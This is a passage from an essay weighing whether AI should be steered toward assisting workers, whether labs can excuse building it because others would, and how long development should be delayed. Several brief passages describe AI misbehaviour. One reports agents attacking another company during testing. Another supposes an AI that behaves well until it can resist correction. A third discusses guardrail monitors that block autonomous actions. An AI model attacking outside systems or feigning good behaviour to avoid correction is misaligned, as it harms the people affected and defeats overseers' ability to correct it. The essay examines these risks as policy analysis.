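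According to Max Roser's *Why Did Renewables Become So Cheap So Fast?* (2020), the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, dropping by about 20 per cent each time total installed capacity doubled. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 per cent of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

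Drago overstates renewables' share of electricity when he puts it at close to half. It was about a third in 2024, much of it from hydroelectric dams, and coal use reached a record that year. Cheap solar power has changed which power plants people build, but it has not eliminated the fossil fuel plants it was meant to replace. This would be a serious weakness in a similar approach to AI if a single dangerous system were enough to cause a catastrophe.

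Unlike solar panels and coal plants, which generate electricity with different technology, AI assistants and autonomous AI workers often run on the same underlying model, so research on one usually improves the other. If four fifths of each year's progress in clean technology in the example carried over to dirty technology, dirty technology would improve by 4 per cent a year instead of standing still, and the subsidy would have to last 73 years instead of 15. A general subsidy for AI that assists people might therefore have little effect on the direction of research. Public money would have more effect if it funded work that does not carry over to autonomous AI, such as tools designed around what a nurse or electrician needs to know.

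The timing also differs. Governments supported solar power for decades while the climate changed slowly, whereas the largest AI companies are improving autonomous systems within months, with budgets few governments could match. But some of the decisions that gave these companies their lead had little to do with profit. Drago points out that Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation funded by donors.

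### Does full automation have to win?

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI able to do a whole job will eventually outcompete AI that helps someone do it. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of people limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. If a robot can do the whole job, a manufacturer can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited.

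The argument is strong if the robot works as well as the person and its owner bears the cost of its mistakes. Consider an office task in which an error causes $1,000 of damage. A worker who costs $60 an hour uses an assistant that costs $3 an hour. Together they finish three tasks an hour and make an error in one of every 500 tasks. An autonomous system does the task for $4 but makes more errors.

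| Who does the task | Cost of the work | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with an assistant, error in 1 task in 500 | $21 | $2 | $23 |
| Autonomous system, error in 1 task in 40 | $4 | $25 | $29 |
| Autonomous system, error in 1 task in 100 | $4 | $10 | $14 |

If the autonomous system makes an error in one task in 40, it is worse for society as a whole, but a company that does not have to pay for the damage will still buy it. Liability law can correct this. Once errors fall below about one in 53 tasks, liability no longer saves the worker's job unless each error does much more damage. At one error in 100 tasks, the worker would have to accept about $33 an hour to compete.

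The price effect works in the opposite direction. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018) that automation can make labour cheaper, which encourages inventors to find new tasks for people. This may be why earlier waves of automation did not leave most people without work. The effect would disappear if AI could learn each new task as soon as someone invented it. Matthew Barnett has estimated a two-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years.

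Which technology is most competitive also depends on what a society permits. If the law requires a doctor to approve each prescription, a fully automated clinic cannot undercut clinics that employ doctors. Barnett and colleagues expect any country that refuses to adopt AI to fall far behind, but they accept that governments may be able to regulate how people use a technology. A country that adopted AI widely and restricted only a few dangerous uses would give up much less than one that refused it.

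### What firms buy now

Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 classified 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface as automation, in which the customer hands over a task with little further involvement. The share was about half in the company's chat application. The next edition, from January 2026, found that assistance had moved back ahead of automation in the chat application, by 52 to 45 per cent. The high figure for the programming interface is unsurprising, because the interface exists to let software call the model without a person.

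Handing over a task is also different from replacing a worker, because a programmer who delegates twenty tasks a day may still be managing the project. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it began hiring people again, after its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Microsoft has found a large market for AI that assists workers. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that its Copilot assistant helped raise revenue from business software subscriptions by 17 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

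Employment figures suggest that AI is replacing some workers. Stanford researchers reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower in jobs such as accounting, where AI can do much of the work, than in jobs that are hard for AI. The 2025 version of the study found the decline mainly where people used AI to automate tasks, and little sign of it where they used AI for help. Overall employment remains strong. Companies are clearly buying AI for both purposes, so the evidence does not yet support the claim that assistance is only a brief stage on the way to replacement. It does not refute the claim either, because Barnett and colleagues expect assistance to lead until autonomous systems become more capable.

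### Proposals for different kinds of AI

Drago proposes AI that individuals control, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He expects people threatened by automation to create a "countermarket" for tools that keep them employable. Individual customers outnumber large companies and change products faster, so developers could learn from them quickly. He also thinks talented researchers have unusual influence because they are scarce. Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer by half after one researcher refused it.

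The success of such tools would depend on how well they perform. Drago hopes that an AI trained on one person's knowledge and values could beat a general system at some of that person's work. But an employer with access to the same AI would have much of what it needed to replace the person, so the law would also have to establish who controls the AI. Drago acknowledges that people who have already lost their incomes will have less to spend, which could shrink the countermarket, so he wants investment in it now. His company builds AI for individual users, so he has a commercial interest here, as the founders of Mechanize do.

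Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson rely more on public policy. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they call for tools that give workers new expertise, for instance by helping an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. They want governments to fund research on these tools and to build enough expertise to judge which ones public schools and hospitals should adopt. Public purchases would enlarge the market, as Germany's guaranteed prices did for solar panels.

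They also want to tax employing workers and owning machines and software at the same rate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the effective American tax rate was over 25 per cent on labour but about 5 per cent on equipment and software. Equal rates would remove this artificial advantage for automation. In the office example, however, cutting the tax on the worker by $12 an hour would lower the cost of a task by only $4, to $19, which is still more than the $14 it costs with an autonomous system.

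Yoshua Bengio and Anthony Aguirre are more concerned about losing control of AI than about wages. The two concerns overlap only partly. A robot that can only clean rooms may put people out of work without threatening humanity, while a very capable AI assistant could help someone design a weapon.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would form theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Researchers could use it to study diseases. It could also estimate the probability that an autonomous system's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

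A guardrail has the clearest market, because insurers or regulators could require one and companies would gain from fewer accidents. But it would also make autonomous systems more attractive. For the system that fails once in 40 tasks, a guardrail that cost $1 a task and caught 80 per cent of errors would cut the total cost from $29 to $10 a task, well below the worker's $23. As a rival to autonomous systems, Scientist AI faces an older objection. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems able to act are more useful and learn better, because they can choose what to investigate. A user could also turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

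Money is another obstacle. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop the idea. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now invest that much roughly every 20 minutes. A government could promise in advance to buy a working system, as several governments and the Gates Foundation did in 2009 when they pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease.

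Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, relies most on law. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Systems that clearly lacked one would face lighter rules. He would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and limit how fast finished systems run.

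Strict liability would give companies a reason to choose Tool AI even when autonomous systems perform better. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and after human extinction nobody could sue. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents, though no insurer could cover the worst ones. Aguirre's proposed limits on computation do not depend on anyone's ability to pay. They would make Tool AI competitive by keeping the most dangerous competing systems off the market, at least in countries that enforced the limits.

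## Dispersed research and the argument that someone else will build it

Limits on computing power can control dangerous AI only if few organisations are able to build it. Many people who work on AI think too many organisations already can. They reason that a company or country that stops will achieve nothing, because someone else will build the same system. This argument combines a factual claim about how many teams could do the work with a moral claim about what each team may therefore do.

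### How many groups could build advanced AI

In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, published the first systematic count of projects that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* listed 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and most published their code. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort based in Lausanne. All six Chinese projects were small, though some belonged to organisations that could afford to expand them quickly.

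Three years later, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum counted 72 projects in 37 countries for GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Most of the increase came from better searching, since they found that 70 projects had already been active in 2017. Of those, 57 were still running in 2020.

Many of the groups that GCRI counted as trying to build AGI had no realistic chance of doing so. The largest project had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing anything like AGI. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are now prominent developers, but none of them existed at the time of the second survey. A list of current projects therefore includes many that will never succeed and omits competitors that investors can create within a few years.

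Cost explains why so few of the 72 became serious contenders. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman started OpenAI in late 2015, they planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and much more capital than they had planned for. Elon Musk, another co-founder, wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024), "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

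About ten companies, known as frontier developers, now train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Meta and xAI. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are usually some months further behind.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies supply almost all the fast memory the chips need. A new developer has to buy or rent chips from this supply chain, so a few companies or governments could block its access.

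### How capabilities spread

Few companies can be the first to build a new kind of AI system, but many more can build one like it later. One reason is that algorithms are becoming more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is almost a threefold improvement each year, toward the low end of published estimates.

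Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train today. The table shows how many it would take later if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year. The costs are based on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Years from now | FLOP, threefold a year | Cost | FLOP, sixfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million | 10²⁶ | $139 million |
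| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | $570,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | $18,000 |

After five years at the higher rate, a private individual could pay for a training run that only a large company or a government can afford today. The table leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. It also leaves out any fall in chip prices, which would lower the cost.

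Small groups may not benefit as much as the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the measured improvement to methods that save more computation on larger models. Efficiency for small models has improved much more slowly.

Leading developers also use better methods themselves. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that greater efficiency lets more people reach existing capabilities but also lets the developers with the most chips develop more advanced ones. The largest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and will have some time to prepare before others can reproduce it.

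Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shorten that time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, down from its estimate of about a year in late 2024. But most developers of these models are large companies, so a short lag does not mean that hundreds of groups could have trained them.

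Developers can also copy a closed model by training their own on its answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to generate 52,000 examples with one of OpenAI's models and train a small open model on them. The small model then followed instructions much as OpenAI's did. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that such copies picked up the original's style but little of its factual knowledge. Cheap copying works better when the developer starts with a strong model.

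People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 Google paper, introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. All eight researchers who wrote it later left the company. Seven co-founded start-ups, and the eighth joined OpenAI.

These forces make it hard to keep a capability scarce for long. But someone has to train a model before anyone can publish, copy or steal it, and departing staff can take only what their employer has already learned. The spread of AI is therefore good evidence that others will follow a leader, but much weaker evidence that they would have developed the same capabilities as soon without one.

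### The replaceability argument

Long before AI companies existed, people argued that it is acceptable to build something dangerous because someone else would build it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job.

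The argument needs four premises:

1. If I do not do the work, someone else will.
2. They will do it about as soon and as well, and the result will be no less harmful.
3. My taking part has no other important effects.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

According to this argument, taking a job is not wrong if someone else would take it anyway. Glover observes that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since someone can always be found for that job too. Tony Blair used the argument in 2002 to defend British arms sales, saying that someone else would supply the weapons if Britain did not, according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*.

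The quickest way to reject the argument is to deny the fourth premise. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Someone who accepts this principle can refuse to build a dangerous AI system even if the refusal changes nothing. Glover thinks the choice should depend on its consequences, and that people who avoid taking part in wrongdoing may leave others worse off.

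He also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every qualified scientist refused to work on chemical weapons, the weapons would not exist. But the scientist proposes to take the job only because someone else is available to do it, and if everyone acted on that rule, the outcome would be the same as before.

Glover himself replies that the third premise is usually false. A scientist who cares about doing good could look for more useful research, which the person who would otherwise take the weapons job might not do. Refusing on principle can also influence colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects grow as people respond to one another, which Glover calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells reduces other people's confidence, so more of them sell. But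 he accepts that side effects aren't always decisive, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might be justified in taking the job.

Glover also warns against treating small harms as zero. In his example, 100 bandits enter a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to when a technology arrives. If a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a thousand days, each has taken away about a day of the world's preparation, even though nobody would notice the loss of one day.

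Kagan (2011) considers harms that occur only when enough people take part, where no individual's act seems to affect the result. He argues that if the acts together cause harm, some of them must trigger it, and people who don't know whether their own act will trigger the harm should take into account the chance that it will. For example, if a company started an extra training run for every 50 engineers it hired, each new engineer would have about a 1 in 50 chance of causing one.

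*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on Glover's paper, warns that if people generally believed harmful acts were acceptable whenever they made no difference, they would use bad versions of this argument to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. The risk is greatest when the job pays well, as it does at AI companies.

### How AI companies use the argument

Altman used the argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk also worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, OpenAI's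 other founders recalled Musk's concern that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives a similar reason for the company's existence. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but calls building it a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

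Glover's scientist claims only that taking the job does no harm, but both companies claim that their participation improves the outcome, because they would build AI more safely or share its benefits more widely than their rivals. Their argument needs a different second premise, that whoever replaced them would do the work worse, and companies are poor judges of whether that is true of their rivals.

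Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, rely less on the claim that they are better than their rivals. They argue that people can only choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They want to hasten it because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

Drago sees a contradiction here, since people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to help. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one. Barnett and colleagues can still consistently hire engineers to speed up automation, because they say that the outcome is fixed but its date is not. But if their work makes automation arrive sooner, others would not have done it just as soon, which contradicts the second premise of the replaceability argument. Mechanize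 is then responsible for the difference, which is to its credit only if faster automation is desirable.

Competition for staff is another reason to doubt that AI developers are easy to replace. According to Transformer, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". If he was right, DeepMind's leaders thought that a small group of researchers mattered a great deal. A company can hire someone else, but that person may be slower or less able, and may come from another AI project. The argument that someone else will build it is therefore stronger for employees with common skills than for the scarce researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire.

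### When one team withdraws

A simple calculation shows how much the number of teams matters. Suppose 20 teams work independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of building a certain dangerous system. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent.

If one team withdraws, the chance that someone builds the technology falls only to 86 per cent. If a shared constraint, such as a limit on chips or strict liability for harm, halves every team's chance of success, the overall chance falls to 64 per cent. The table compares these results with those for a field of four strong teams and for a technology that is easy to build.

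| Teams | No change | One team withdraws | Every team's chance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teams, 10% each | 88% | 86% | 64% |
| 4 teams, 41% each | 88% | 79% | 60% |
| 20 teams, 50% each | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

When many teams are working on a technology, one team's decision to stop matters much less than a constraint on all of them. Even if people are right that a single company cannot prevent advanced AI, governments acting together might be able to. But the last row shows that if the technology is easy enough to build, even a constraint that halves every team's chance of success has almost no effect on whether someone builds it.

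Only a few developers currently lead at the frontier of AI, so the withdrawal of one could matter quite a lot. As efficiency improves and more teams can build a given system, one developer's withdrawal will matter less.

Withdrawal can also delay a technology even when it does not prevent it. If 20 teams each have a 1 per cent chance of success every year, the average wait for the first success is about 5.5 years. Removing one team adds about three months to that wait, while halving every team's chance adds about five years.

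### Teams that influence one another

Real AI developers are not independent, so one company's withdrawal can raise or lower its rivals' chances of success. Its staff, customers and investors may move to those rivals. In the example with 20 teams, this would cancel the effect of the withdrawal if it raised each remaining team's chance from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. But rivals also learn from a leader's results. If losing those results lowered each remaining team's chance to 8 per cent, the chance that anyone succeeded would fall to 79 per cent, compared with 86 per cent if the teams were independent.

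A leader's success also attracts competitors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although, according to Drago, most people at the company did not expect it to succeed. Google responded by hurrying out a rival chatbot and merging its two main AI laboratories, and investors put far more money into the field. Drago thinks that this release and earlier choices have brought general intelligence decades closer, and cites the fact that experts now expect it much sooner than they used to. This is weak evidence for so large an effect, because experts may have learned that AI was easier to build than they had thought. But the release clearly brought forward much spending.

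The belief that someone else will build AI has led more people to build it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared Google. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted a greater focus on safety left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, launched xAI in 2023 and said it would be a safer alternative. This resembles one of Glover's spirals, because each new company gives the next another rival to worry about.

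These effects can reverse the case for starting a careful company. Suppose there are again 20 teams with a 10 per cent chance each, and that the first system anyone builds has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 17.6 per cent. If a careful company joins with the same chance of success but a system half as dangerous, and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls slightly, to 17.4 per cent. But if the company's results and publicity raise each rival's chance from 10 to 12 per cent, the total risk rises to 18.2 per cent. The company would then need about a 41 per cent chance of success, more than three times that of any rival, for its entry to reduce the risk.

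The company could do more good by making its rivals more careful. If its example or lobbying lowered the danger of their systems from 20 to 19 per cent, the total risk would fall to 17.3 per cent, even with the extra competition. Anthropic similarly says that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. A safety-focused company's case for staying at the frontier may therefore depend more on whether other developers adopt its precautions than on building the most powerful AI first.

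## Should AI development be slowed or accelerated?

Whether people can slow AI down is a separate question from whether they should. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and disputes a passage in which Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The objection that a pause is undesirable would matter even to a government with full control over the pace of AI, because it would still have to weigh the benefits of waiting against the losses.

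For years, many people who feared that AI might wipe out humanity hardly considered delaying it. They hoped to build a safe system before someone else built a dangerous one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that not building the dangerous machine was also worth considering, at least while nobody knew how dangerous it was. She also pointed out that safety researchers put great effort into a very hard technical problem because it was hard, yet took the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. Her essay makes a good case for taking the option seriously, though a pause could do more harm than good even if it were possible.

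### Positions in late 2026

The people who want the longest delay think nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) points out that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

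Others want to slow AI development without stopping it, which they call "pacing". An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement later. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him.

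Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks pacing is far too little. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe option is to stop. In November Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that, given this promise, his comparison should have had the driver slowing to 85 rather than 50.

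Accelerationists think delay is the greater harm. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize want full automation sooner for the sake of wealth and medical cures. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a different reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

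Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that superintelligence will soon transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise them. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build AI. If they are right, society already has most of the time that a pause would provide. But slow adoption does not prevent damage from a system that has not been released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

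### How long to wait depends on who counts

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for patience and, 23 years later, a detailed case against waiting very long. The two cases are consistent because he considers the interests of different groups of people in each.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) calculates that delaying space colonization forgoes an enormous number of potential lives, because the energy of other stars goes unused. But those stars will last for billions of years. If a future in space would last one billion years, a delay of *d* years loses only *d* billionths of it, while extinction loses all of it. The paper therefore equates one percentage point of extinction risk with a delay of about ten million years. On this reasoning, someone who counts future people equally should care far more about survival than about speed.

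Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, people gain expected years of life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below 97 per cent. This compares launching immediately with never launching. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

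The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. Let *m*₀ be the share of people who die each year without superintelligence, *m*₁ the share who would die with it, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of a fatal launch. Under Bostrom's assumptions, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *k* is about 0.105. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which gives a threshold of 18.6 per cent. The optimal wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

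Bostrom sets the death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which makes short delays look too harmful. He also says that 170,000 people die each day, which amounts to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. His figure gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. At the actual death rate, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent, and the wait when starting from 20 per cent rises to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population is ageing.

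In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) instead counts the whole future of humanity. The risk of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Toby Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural hazards add up to about 0.035 per cent a year. The table applies each approach to a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

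| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% die | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People alive now, actual death rate | 0.75% die | 6% | About 11 years |
| All future generations | 0.035% chance of extinction | 0.3% | About 39 years |

People who agree about the danger and about safety research can therefore disagree by decades about timing. The calculation also assumes that safety work will keep improving at the same rate, and nobody knows whether it will.

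Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have the finished AI system to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause before using it widely. In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent for the following year. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent in 1.3 years, after which further delay would reduce the risk too little to justify waiting.

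His plan relies on people being willing to stop when stopping is hardest. A company that had just built such a system could earn a fortune by selling it, and its government might want it for military use. The system would also have to stay under control while researchers studied it. People who want to pause earlier doubt that developers would stop, that the system would stay under control, or both.

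In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism and said he found accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse considering only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks those interests are one part of a more complicated moral view.

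### How much risk greater wealth would justify

AI might make people much richer as well as healthier. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction that wealth would justify. In the simplest model by Jones, an economist at Stanford, people choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability *δ* of ending humanity. They should stop when

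*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *c* is a person's consumption and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year (*g*) and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction (*δ*). Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should use the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as they get richer.

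| If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Stop when consumption has grown | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half as much | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| One quarter as much | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| One eighth as much | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

In the second row, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 if today's consumption is 1, so it reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. Consumption growing at 10 per cent a year reaches that level in about four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below the starting *v* of 6, so people should not start, whichever row describes them. Jones says that he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

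In a second version of the model, people face the danger only once, when they introduce the AI. On the assumption in the table's second row, 10 per cent growth would justify a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent. This is because extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, while in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as a year that extinction would take away.

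The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on longer lives. It also assumes that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

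### Growth that lowers risk, and waiting to learn

Slowing all technology could make extinction more likely. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons. Faster growth shortens the time people spend at each level of technology, including levels where they have dangerous weapons and poor defences. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk might then rise and later fall as countries develop, as some kinds of pollution have. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

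This is a good argument against stopping all technology, which Bostrom and Ord also oppose, but a weaker one for speeding up AI. Another version of the paper limits the claim to acceleration that is neutral between sectors, whereas AI companies are accelerating one technology that may itself be the main danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, pay for dangerous technology because they fear their rivals.

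The argument from shorter exposure also depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful AI from the danger of each step to a more powerful one. The danger of having it builds up over time, so faster development reduces it. The danger of taking a step is the same whether the step takes a month or a year. Unless people use the extra time to learn, slowing down therefore makes them no safer from the step and exposes them for longer to the systems they already have.

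One way to learn about a technology's risks is to adopt it gradually. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster, and if it does, some businesses that adopted it cannot switch back to the old one. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

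Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous and that, if it is, small trials have a 30 per cent chance each year of revealing the danger. After five years of trials that reveal no danger, the chance that the AI is dangerous falls to about 4 per cent, and wider use is easier to justify. But this reasoning applies only to dangers that small trials can reveal. An AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would also pass the trials, and society might not recover from its first failure.

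### Does extra time make AI safer?

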